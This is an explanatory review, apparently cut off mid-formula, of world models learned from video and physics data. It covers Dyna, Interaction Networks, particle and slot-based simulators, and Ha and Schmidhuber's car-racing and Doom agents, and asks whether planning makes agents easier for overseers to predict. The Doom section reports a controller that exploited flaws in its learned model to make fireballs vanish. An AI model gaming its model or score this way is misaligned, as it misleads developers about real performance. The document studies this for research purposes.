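# World Models Learned from Video: How Agents Plan with Them, and Whether They Make Agents Easier to Predict

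## What a learned world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually given what an agent does in it. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that plays a puzzle game or the software that steers a car. Engineers train the model, nearly always a neural network, on records of what happened, then use it to estimate what would happen next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three properties that set a world model apart from other predictors. First, its predictions are action-conditioned, which means they depend on the action the agent takes. Second, it can predict many steps ahead by taking its own output as input. Third, some later process uses its predictions to make decisions. A weather forecast has the second property and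 often the third, but not the first, because the forecaster's actions don't affect the weather.

An agent that uses a world model to compare predicted futures before it acts leaves a record of what it expects to do, and people may be able to read that record. But comparing futures also lets the agent find courses of action that its builders never considered. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

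Long before neural networks learned world models, Craik (1943) suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives in that model before acting. In one of his examples, an engineer who can design a bridge in the mind does not have to build several and test them by sending trains over them. His other example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but reproduces the rise and fall of the water. On this view, a model need not look like what it represents, and designers of world models still disagree about whether to predict images or only compressed summaries. Craik added that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

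*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs for agents that learn by trial and error. On a navigation task, a Dyna agent learned from its real moves, used the same experience to build a model of the world, and planned routes with that model while still improving it. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) allowed for models that were "ofttimes incorrect".

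### The basic terms, in a box-pushing puzzle

Several experiments on planning agents use Sokoban, a puzzle game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi invented in 1981, according to *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021). The player moves around a grid of walls and floor, one square at a time, and must get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward, but only if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when an agent should stop and reconsider, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player can undo any mistake.

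The usual research version of Sokoban has an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. That is small, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Memorising solutions does not help either. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, generated a new level for every attempt, and fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats.

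The puzzle Sokoban illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scores. An observation is what the agent receives at one moment, such as an image of the board. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. In Sokoban, that means the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and player, all of which the image shows. An action is one of the four moves. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action.

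A reward is a number that scores a single step. Weber and colleagues deducted 0.1 for every step, gave 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, took 1 away for pushing it off again, gave 10 for finishing the level, and ended each attempt after 120 steps. Without the small rewards, an agent that moves at random would have nothing to learn from, because it would almost never finish a level. The deduction for pushing a box off stops the agent from gaining points by repeatedly pushing the same box on and off a target.

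Value is the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows a given policy. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The difference between reward and value explains why Sokoban favours looking ahead. Consider a level that takes 50 moves to solve, about the average for the best agents that Weber and colleagues trained. Without discounting, solving it earns 4 points for the boxes and 10 for finishing, less 5 for the steps, or 9 in all. If the first move pushes a box into a corner, the agent can place at most three boxes before time runs out, for a total of 3 − 12 = −9. The value of the position drops by 18 points, but the immediate reward is −0.1, the same as for a harmless move.

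An agent can avoid such moves by learning from many lost levels what an unwinnable position looks like, or by working out the consequences of a move before making it. Researchers have had to settle by experiment whether a model-free agent, one trained without a separate component that predicts the environment, can also do the second.

### Predicting the next state, and the one after

In its simplest form a world model is a probability distribution,

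p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which gives the probability of each possible next state sₜ₊₁ when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. In Sokoban one next state has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. On a street the distribution spreads out, since a pedestrian at the kerb may step off or wait. Wang and colleagues separate this uncertainty, which lies in the environment, from the uncertainty that comes from the model's own lack of knowledge. More training data can reduce the second kind. It cannot tell the model what the pedestrian will do.

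Outside board games, the agent seldom sees the whole state. A photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, and a camera cannot see a cup behind a cereal box. The agent has to use its earlier observations and actions to infer what is missing. Many world models do this with a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it at each step using the newest observation and action. Training adjusts the update so that the list retains information that helps prediction, perhaps the speed of the ball or the last known place of the cup. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this recurrent state as the model's running summary of the past. Such a compact summary is called a latent state, often written zₜ, and many world models predict the next latent state instead of the next image.

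Compression saves a great deal of computation but discards information. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has dropped out of view. If the latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may choose it, and the robot may have too little time to stop.

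What a model can learn also depends on its training data. Recorded interaction includes observations, the actions the agent took between them, and often rewards, while passive video has only observations. A network trained on film of traffic can learn that cars tend to stop at red lights, because drivers mostly do, but this doesn't teach it what would happen if a particular car accelerated. Oh places this difference on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning, where one rung is seeing which things occur together and the next is knowing what an intervention would bring about. Because video is plentiful and records of actions are scarce, much recent work either trains on video first and then adds a smaller amount of recorded interaction, or infers from the video what the actions might have been.

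To look more than one step ahead, an agent feeds each predicted state back into the model with another action. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and its errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 5 steps in a row right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The probability falls to 86% for 15 steps and about 60% for 50 steps, the length of a typical Sokoban solution.

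Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often too optimistic. After its first mistake, the model is predicting from a state that never occurred, perhaps one with a box missing, and its training may not have prepared it for that. On the other hand, an error about the colour of a wall may never matter. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, without intermediate predictions that could be wrong, and reported better choices of action than with a one-step model. A more common remedy is to keep rollouts short and start again from a fresh observation after every real step. This limits the drift but does not remove the danger of model exploitation, in which the agent prefers a behaviour because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well.

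### Planning, practice and testing

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model: planning, learning from imagined experience, and evaluating a policy. Which use is chosen determines whether the agent still uses the model when it acts. This matters to an overseer, the person or system responsible for foreseeing, checking and, if necessary, stopping what the agent does.

In decision-time planning, the agent compares the predicted consequences of possible actions before each move. With four actions and a horizon of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, and a computer can try them all. With 50 steps there are about 10³⁰, so planners can test only some of them. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on world models that accept actions written in ordinary language, briefly traces how the methods developed. PlaNet, a 2019 system, used the cross-entropy method, in which the planner draws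 many random action sequences, runs each through the model, keeps the few with the best predicted results, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats. MuZero, from 2020, searches a branching tree of possible moves. Several recent systems use no reward and instead favor action sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to an image of the desired one. In model-predictive control, the agent carries out only the beginning of its chosen sequence, observes the result and plans again.

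An agent can also use a world model before it acts, by training its policy on imagined rollouts. The policy improves from imagined successes and failures much as it would from real ones. *LaLa-World* puts the Dreamer systems and IRIS in this group. The trained policy can act quickly because it doesn't need to consult the model, but an overseer may then have no plan to read when the agent acts. Wang and colleagues add that such a policy can keep biases it learned from imagined experience after the model is no longer in use. Dyna was already somewhat similar, since it did no planning between perceiving and acting.

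The third use of a world model is to test an agent without changing it. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes WorldEval, a project that ranks different robot policies, and successive versions of the same policy, entirely in the world model's simulations. It also uses the model to detect unsafe behaviour. This is cheaper than running every candidate on a real robot and avoids the risk of injury. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of a good result depends on whether the simulated conditions cover those the robot will meet and whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test. A policy trained in a flawed model will tend to look good when it is tested in the same model.

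### What it means to predict an agent

An agent can be predictable in several senses. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) defines two of them for a trained agent. The first is about which L actions the agent is likely to take next, given its current state and action. The second is about how likely a specified event is to happen at least once in the next L steps. For a self-driving car, whether it will turn left or right in the next minute is a question about actions, and whether it will run a red light in that minute is a question about an event.

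A forecaster can be good at predicting a car's actions without being good at predicting the outcome, and vice versa. If errors are independent, a forecaster who gets each action right 95% of the time will get five in a row right only 77% of the time, but may still know where the car is going. Rare events pose a different problem, because a forecaster who always predicts that the car will not run a red light will nearly always be right, but will give no warning when it does.

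An overseer may also want to know what the agent will do in unfamiliar situations, such as when a car that has driven only in sunshine first drives in snow. Records of past behaviour are a weaker guide here, because their patterns may hold only under the old conditions. New Sokoban levels are a mild test of this, because the layout changes but the rules and style of puzzle stay the same.

Full access to the policy does not answer any of these questions, because the agent's later actions depend on states that have not occurred yet. Chung and colleagues compare two ways of predicting those actions. One is to read the agent's internal computation. An explicit planner plans by querying a separate world model or simulator, so its computation includes rollouts that a person can often interpret directly. An implicit planner has no separate world model, but its internal computation behaves like planning,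 and any plan it has is hard to find in its network's activity. An agent that replans after every step may drop even a plan that a person can read.

The other way is to run the agent in a simulation and watch what it does. If the learned simulation matched reality perfectly, this would give the exact probabilities of future actions and events. In practice, errors compound as the simulation runs, as they do in any rollout. The simulation also has to produce the same kind of input that the agent normally receives. For a car that steers by camera, that means realistic video of the road ahead, including how the scene changes when the car turns.

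## Interaction Networks: simulating physics object by object

Realistic video is hard for a learned simulator to produce, so it is easier to leave out images at first and give the network a list of objects with their positions and velocities. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulator that works this way and was trained to predict the motion of orbiting bodies, bouncing balls and falling strings.

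An Interaction Network represents a scene as a graph. Each node is an object, with a state oⱼ that includes its position, velocity and fixed properties such as mass. Each edge is a relation from one object (the sender) to another (the receiver), and may have its own properties rₖ, such as the stiffness of a spring. A spring connecting two balls counts as two relations, because each ball pulls on the other.

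The model predicts a time step in three stages. First, a relation network f_R computes the effect of each relation:

eₖ = f_R(oᵢ, oⱼ, rₖ).

The model then adds up all the effects that reach the same object. Finally, an object network f_O predicts what that object does next from its state, the summed effects and any outside influence xⱼ, such as gravity:

pⱼ = f_O(oⱼ, xⱼ, Σeₖ).

In the experiments, pⱼ was the object's next velocity, and a fixed rule used it to update the object's position. Battaglia and colleagues proposed, but did not test, including an agent's action in xⱼ, which would make the prediction action-conditioned. Two years later, *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) applied related networks to planning and policy learning, with the parts of a jointed body as nodes and its joints as edges.

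### One step, with numbers

Suppose two balls of mass 1 lie at rest on a line, at positions 0 and 1.5, connected by a spring of rest length 1 and stiffness 2. The spring is stretched by 0.5, so it pulls each ball towards the other with a force of 2 × 0.5 = 1. An ideal relation network would return +1 for the left ball and −1 for the right one. Each ball receives only one effect, so the effects don't need to be summed yet.

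The object network turns these effects into velocities. A force of 1 on a mass of 1 gives an acceleration of 1, which changes the velocity by 0.1 over a time step of 0.1. The left ball now moves at +0.1 and the right ball at −0.1. At that speed, each ball travels 0.01 during the time step, so the new positions are 0.01 and 1.49. The second step starts from these predictions. The spring is now 0.48 too long, so the force is 0.96, and the balls reach 0.0296 and 1.4704.

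The effects that a trained relation network outputs need not be recognizable physical quantities such as forces. Battaglia and colleagues represented each effect as a list of 50 numbers whose meaning was learned in training. A person can read the predicted positions and velocities directly, but may not be able to interpret the effects used to compute them.

If we add a third ball at position 3 and connect it to the ball at 1.5 with an identical spring, the relation network runs four times instead of twice. The middle ball receives −1 from the left and +1 from the right, so it stays still while the outer balls move inwards. The model needs no new weights, because it applies the same relation network to every pair and the same object network to every ball. An ordinary network with inputs for exactly two balls has no input for a third. Adding up the effects on each ball also helps, because a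 sum can take any number of effects and doesn't depend on their order.

Sharing also makes training more efficient. A scene with six bodies that all attract each other has 6 × 5 = 30 relations, so each time step gives the relation network 30 training examples. A scene with twelve bodies has 132 relations, each of which is still one body pulling on another. But the total pull on a body can be stronger than any in the object network's training data, so sharing doesn't guarantee accuracy in larger scenes.

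Battaglia and colleagues tested this by training a model on six bodies and then changing the number. On six bodies, its mean squared error in velocity was 0.25, compared with 82 for assuming that velocities stay the same and 76 for a version of the model with no relation effects. On twelve, its error rose to 7.8, compared with 5.2 for a model trained on twelve and 166 for assuming constant velocity. On three, its error was 0.052, lower even than the 0.21 of a model trained on three, perhaps because it had learned more about how bodies interact from the busier scenes.

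The model was trained only on single steps, but it could simulate thousands, and the results usually looked the same as those of the physics engine that had supplied the training data. The two sometimes diverged because tiny errors grow quickly in systems like these, so a rollout can look natural while putting a ball in the wrong place. That might be good enough for an animation, but not for a robot trying to catch the ball.

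### Finding the objects in video

An Interaction Network must be given the objects it simulates. *Visual Interaction Networks* (Watters, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2017) added an image-processing network that infers them from six frames of video. This network takes three consecutive frames at a time and produces a list of 64 numbers for each object. Three interaction networks then predict the next state from the states one, two and four steps back, respectively, and a further network combines their predictions. A simple final layer converts each list into a position and a velocity.

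Training still required the true positions and velocities as targets. The image network also had a fixed number of places for objects, which made it less flexible than the original design. But the simulator kept a separate state for each object throughout a rollout, unlike the recurrent simulators that predict whole frames.

The test videos showed coloured balls moving over small photographs. After 50 predicted steps, the average error in position was within 7.5% of the frame's width, but it varied widely with the physics: 0.8% for three balls under gravity, 4.6% for balls on springs and 15.1% for billiards. Billiards is hard to predict because a small error in where two balls meet can greatly change their directions afterwards. A model with the same image network but no separate network for relations had an error of 30.8% on billiards. The advantage is less clear over eight steps. Watters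 and colleagues write that their model beat the other video-based models on every dataset, but their table lists slightly lower errors for the model without a relation network.

In another test, the researchers hid one of the balls on springs. The model could locate the hidden ball only from its pull on the others, and it was accurate to within 4% of the frame's width over the first eight steps. This is a simple example of a latent state representing something the camera can't see.

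More surprisingly, the model predicted better over 50 steps from video than an Interaction Network did from the true starting states. On springs, its error was 4.6%, compared with 6.3% for the Interaction Network. Watters and colleagues suggest that the image network's small errors during training had prepared the model to predict from the imperfect states that occur in any model's rollout.

### From objects to particles

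In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) added such imperfections on purpose by slightly corrupting the velocities in the training data, so that the model learned to recover from errors like its own. The noise made single-step predictions worse, but a moderate amount made long rollouts better.

Their main change was to replace objects with particles. Water, sand and "goop", a thick material that deforms, do not divide into a few objects, but thousands of particles can represent all three. Each particle is a node that stores its recent velocities and material type, and edges join nearby particles. In each time step, the network passes information along the edges ten times, so a particle can respond to others beyond its immediate neighbours. The network then predicts each particle's acceleration, and a fixed rule updates the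 velocity and then the position, as in the spring example.

Because the simulator applies the same networks to every particle, it could handle larger scenes than it was trained on, much as the Interaction Network had. A model trained on scenes of about 2,500 water particles ran for 5,000 steps in a space 32 times larger, which held 85,000 particles by the end. The researchers judged this test by eye. On ordinary test scenes with water and ramps, they measured a mean squared error of 0.0116 in a container about 1 unit wide, or a typical error of roughly a tenth of the container's width in each coordinate. The water flowed plausibly, but individual particles were often well out of place.

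Representing a scene as particles also removed the need to specify where one object ends and another begins. In a scene with a box floating in water, the box kept its shape even though nothing in the model forced its particles to stay together. An earlier particle model had needed a special mechanism to preserve an object's shape.

The training data still came from conventional simulators, which supplied the true position of every particle. *Learning 3D Particle-based Simulators from RGB-D Videos* (Whitney, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues, 2023) introduced Visual Particle Dynamics, which learns from video that records the distance to each point as well as its colour. The system turns pixels into points in three-dimensional space, predicts how the points will move, and draws the predicted scene from a chosen camera position. Training adjusts all three parts together to reduce errors in the drawn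 image, so nobody has to label objects or supply their true positions.

Whitney and colleagues compared Visual Particle Dynamics with SlotFormer, which represents a flat image as a small set of objects, and with a version of their own model that compressed the whole scene into a single list of numbers. They scored the predicted video in decibels, where an increase of 10 means the squared error is a tenth as large. For soft objects that collide, Visual Particle Dynamics scored 28.7, SlotFormer 23.1 and the single-list version 22.4. For hard objects in plain colours, SlotFormer scored higher than Visual Particle Dynamics, at 30.9 to 29.0. Dividing a scene into objects worked well for rigid, uniform objects but less well for those that deformed or had detailed textures.

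A person can also edit the points and run the scene again. In one video, a soft ball and a cylinder fall and squash together on the floor. When the researchers deleted the ball's points, the cylinder landed without the dent in its top. When they deleted the floor, both objects kept falling without changing shape. An overseer could use the same method to ask what would happen if an obstacle were missing. However, the system had no labels for "ball" or "floor", so the researchers had to group the points themselves.

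Visual Particle Dynamics produces blurry predictions in very long rollouts and needs depth measurements for training. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a similar system that works from ordinary colour video if several cameras film the scene.

### Planning with objects

Most object-centred world models of 2025 and 2026 again represent a scene as a handful of objects, but they learn what those objects are instead of being given them. Many use Slot Attention, a 2020 method that starts with a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers, and makes them compete to represent different parts of an image. Ideally, one slot represents the robot's gripper, another the block it is pushing and a third the background. The model then predicts how the slots change with each action.

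Researchers often compare these systems with two world models that have no object structure. DINO-WM divides the image into a grid of patches and predicts the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from each patch. LeWorldModel compresses the entire image into one list of numbers. A common test is PushT, in which the planner steers a round pusher to move a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal image.

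The clearest benefit of slots is reduced computation. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) roughly matched DINO-WM's performance on PushT with about 1% as many input features, and its planner ran more than eight times faster. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports a similar reduction.

Nam and colleagues also hid the recent history of whole objects during training, so that the model had to infer it from the other objects. On videos of colliding shapes, this raised the model's accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a particular object, from 48% to 69%. It is less clear that hiding objects helps an agent act. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the PushT experiment with a better method of finding objects. Their model succeeded 84.7% of the time without hidden objects or readings of the pusher's position,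 about the same as the full Causal-JEPA recipe's 85.3%. Success fell to 72% when they hid one object and to 34% when they hid two. They conclude that the extra training had mainly made up for poor slots.

In the experiments, planning success on PushT had a correlation of 0.96 with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, although the benefit levelled off once the slots were good. On a second task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the benefit levelled off early, partly because the usual measures of slot quality depend mostly on the large arm and hardly at all on the small cube.

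*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) reports the strongest planning results for slots. Its model learns a state for each slot and one for the whole scene, and the planner can use either. The table gives success rates in per cent. Sub-JEPA is a variant of LeWorldModel. The mean includes two further tasks, and on each of them the best models scored about the same.

| World model | State used for planning | PushT | Cube | Mean of four tasks |
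|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM | Slots | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM | Whole scene | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Sub-JEPA | Whole scene | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| DINO-WM | Grid of patches | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel | Whole scene | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they come from the same trained models and the same planner, while the other rows are published results for systems that differ in several ways at once. The slots' success came partly from training with whole-scene prediction. When Donninelli and Panizon removed it, success on PushT fell from 98% to 56%, although they trained only one model of each kind for this test.

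Some of the apparent advantage of object-based models has other causes. Nazirjonov and colleagues changed colours, sizes and shapes after training. Their slot model performed best with new object colours, but DINO-WM was close behind, while LeWorldModel did very badly. The first two build on pretrained vision features, which probably explain most of their lead over LeWorldModel. All three failed when the objects had new shapes, since a block with a different outline moves differently when pushed.

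Policies trained in imagination can also do worse when the world model represents objects separately. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, compared an object-centred model with DreamerV3, which keeps one latent state for the whole scene. The two predicted video about equally well, but the policies that learned from object states did worse than DreamerV3's. They reached for a cube but struggled to grasp and lift it. The model's state for the cube began to change as the robot arm came near, before it touched the cube. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this disturbed the policy, though they ran each version only twice. The result agrees with Kim's (2026) general point, in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, that a state can be good enough for prediction but not for control. One possible remedy is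 to model contacts explicitly. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this and reports that policies learn faster and generalise better than with other world models.

### How much a person can read

Kim also suggests that separate objects may be easier to intervene on and reason about than one dense list of numbers. This is the main attraction for an overseer, because a plan that predicts where the gripper, the block and the cup will go is easier to check than one made of unlabelled numbers.

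Slots separate information about objects less cleanly than pictures of them suggest. Donninelli and Panizon trained simple readouts to recover positions from each slot on PushT. From the slot that covered the pusher, they could recover the pusher's position with a correlation of 0.999, but also the block's position with a correlation of 0.87. Even the background slot gave the block's position with a correlation of 0.88. This may be partly because the pusher is usually near the block. Still, deleting the block's slot might not remove all information about the block.

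A model can also plan well without being easy to interpret. When Donninelli and Panizon removed the part of training that kept each slot on the same kind of content, the slots overlapped more and separated objects from the background less clearly, but the success rate on PushT only fell from 98% to 97%. Developers who select models only for success would have little reason to keep the more interpretable one.

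The number of slots is another limit. Donninelli and Panizon set it by hand for each task, at two or four, and leave to future work scenes where objects disappear from view or vary in number. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) describes a system that infers a separate action for each particle, and these actions can account for events such as a new object entering the scene. Some things also have no obvious place in a list of objects. In the cube task, Nazirjonov and colleagues' model put the robot arm and its shadow in the same slot.

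Designers can make object states readable by deciding in advance what they contain. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for planning when some objects hide others, predicts whether each object will move, how far it will move and whether the movement is physically valid. Its perception sometimes reports objects that do not exist, so it learns to predict that these stay still. The state leaves out orientation, so an overseer who read the plan could see that a mug would slide ten centimetres but not that it would tip over.

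## Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models: an agent trained inside a recurrent network's predictions

Object-based simulators need a way to divide a scene into parts, whereas a recurrent network can process whole frames and store the relevant information in its latent state. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) trained such networks to predict future frames of ten Atari games, a 3D car-racing game and randomly generated mazes, given the player's actions.

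During a rollout, such a network receives a few real frames and then predicts later frames from its own output. If it was trained only on true frames, it has not been trained to handle the small errors in that output. Chiappa and colleagues varied how many steps in a row the network had to continue from its own predictions during training, and found that more steps generally made predictions 100 frames ahead more accurate. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a network trained only on true frames soon lost the fish on the screen and added no new ones, while one trained on its own predictions kept adding fish, mostly in the right places.

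Chiappa and colleagues favoured the explanation that long runs of its own predictions force the network to learn how things move, rather than teaching it to correct its own errors, which was the aim when Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues later corrupted their training data. A network that gets a true frame at every step is never penalised for an error that only matters later, so it can use its capacity for fine detail. In support of this, alternating between true and predicted frames worked less well than putting the predicted ones in a single block, because with alternation the network never had to predict more than two steps on its own. Training on predicted frames also made the fish blurrier, and in Breakout the network failed to draw the ball properly.

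People could play inside these simulators for hundreds of steps, but their play also revealed errors. Simulators that had trained only on their own predictions were less accurate in unfamiliar situations, perhaps because they had fit too closely to the play of the trained agent that supplied the data. In one maze, a player walked through a painting on a wall. Some simulators had also learned to predict an event from a sequence of actions that always accompanied it in the data, rather than from its cause. An agent training in such a simulator might bring about the event just by taking those actions.

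The simulators were deterministic, so they predicted only one future for each sequence of actions. Drawing every frame also took a lot of computation. In the Atari games, a version that updated its latent state without drawing frames used about 200 million fewer calculations per step.

### The parts of the agent

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent whose world model predicts a probability distribution over latent states instead of predicting frames. The agent usually goes by *World Models*, the title of an earlier version of the paper. It has three parts, labelled V, M and C.

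V, for vision, is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The first network reduces each frame from 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each) to a short list, zₜ, which has 32 numbers in the car-racing experiment. The second network produces an approximate copy of the frame from that list. Training makes the copy more accurate, but also adds a little noise to zₜ and keeps its values within a standard range. As a result, the second network can still draw a sensible frame from a slightly wrong list, which helps when the list is a prediction.

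M, for memory, is a recurrent network with a hidden state hₜ that summarises what has happened so far. It outputs a probability distribution for the next compressed frame,

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ),

in the form of a mixture of five bell curves. The mixture matters when the future can go in distinct ways. A monster may throw a fireball or not, and a network that had to give one answer might predict the average, a faint half-fireball that never occurs in the game. A mixture can put one curve on each outcome. To produce an actual next state, as *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) explains, the program picks one of the curves at random according to their weights and then draws a value from it.

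C, the controller, is the policy, and Ha and Schmidhuber made it as simple as they could. It multiplies zₜ and hₜ by a table of weights and adds a constant:

aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b.

In car racing, zₜ has 32 numbers, hₜ has 256, and there are three controls, so C has (32 + 256) × 3 + 3 = 867 adjustable numbers. V and M together have about 4.8 million.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which an agent acted at random, trained V on the frames and then trained M on the compressed frames and actions. Neither network received reward information. They trained C with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that works much like the cross-entropy method but samples controllers instead of action sequences. Each round tested 64 controllers on 16 games each. The method needs only a final score for each game, but it becomes impractical beyond a few thousand adjustable numbers, which is one reason to keep C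 small.

### Car racing

The car-racing game generates a new track each time and rewards the driver for covering it quickly. An average of 900 over 100 tracks counts as solving the task, and the best score on the public leaderboard was 838. For car racing, C was trained in the real game. The complete agent averaged 906, and Ha and Schmidhuber believed it was the first to solve the task.

To find out what M contributed, Ha and Schmidhuber removed it and gave C only the compressed current frame. The average score fell to 632, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer to C raised the average only to 788, even though C then had 1,443 adjustable numbers, more than it has in the complete agent. C's size therefore doesn't explain M's benefit. The comparison doesn't show whether C needed predictions in particular or would have done as well with any good summary of earlier frames.

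C used M's hidden state but never ran M forward to compare possible futures, so the agent did not plan at decision time. An overseer who looked inside the agent during a race would find 256 numbers carrying information about the next moment, but no intended route.

Because V was trained without rewards, it was also not trained to favor details that mattered for the task. It failed to reproduce the road tiles that earn points in the racing game, but it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail in the second experiment, which was based on the shooting game Doom.

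### Learning Doom inside the predictions

For the Doom experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller without any practice in the real game. In the scenario, Take Cover, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

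They again trained V and M on 10,000 games of random play. M now also predicted the probability that the player would die in the next frame, and the imagined game ended when this rose above 50%. This allowed M to replace Doom in training C. C chose a move, M predicted the next latent state and whether the player was still alive, and the cycle repeated without rendering any frames. They used the real game only to collect the random play and to test the finished controller.

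In early runs, the controller learned to survive in a way that is impossible in Doom. In some imagined games, it moved so that the monsters never fired. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons for this. First, M only approximates the game and could not keep the number of monsters right, so some of its imagined games break the real game's rules. Second, the controller receives M's hidden state, which in an imagined game is the game engine's memory, whereas a person playing Doom sees only the screen. The controller could learn which moves put that memory into a state that produces no fireballs.

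To make such tricks harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted the temperature, τ, which controls how randomly the program draws the next state. At τ = 1, the program uses the probabilities that M learned. For other values, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at τ = 1, that chance rises to about 16% at τ = 1.3. It falls to about 1% at τ = 0.5 and to less than one in a billion at τ = 0.1.

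Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games. The figure after each ± is the spread between games.

| Temperature τ | Score in imagined games | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
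| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best on public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller nearly always survived the full minute in the simulated game but lasted less than six seconds in the real one, slightly worse than moving at random. The simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so the controller could survive without learning to dodge.

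Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It probably also made tricks less reliable, because moves that depend on a precise hidden state may fail when each new state is partly random, while dodging fireballs still works. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than Doom, with fireballs that could swerve unpredictably, and the controller scored higher in Doom than in training. At 1.3, the imagined game was so hard that the controller learned less, although its results in Doom varied less.

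The imagined scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a developer who picked the controller with the highest imagined score would have picked the one that played worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only because they could test the controllers in that game. Even the controller trained at 1.15 was erratic, and the spread in its scores suggests that many games ended before step 750.

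### From a small error to a wrong score

The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest total error in the probabilities of the next state. Half of ε_T is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that noticeably affect the value.

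Suppose the model predicts every reward correctly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so that ε_T = 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, the highest possible value is 10, and the lemma limits the error to 0.9. For the same model with γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, the highest possible value is 100, and the limit is 99, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

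Part of the problem lies in the lemma. It adds a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead kept track of how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step in this example, so at least 0.99ᵗ remains after t steps. Their improved bound is

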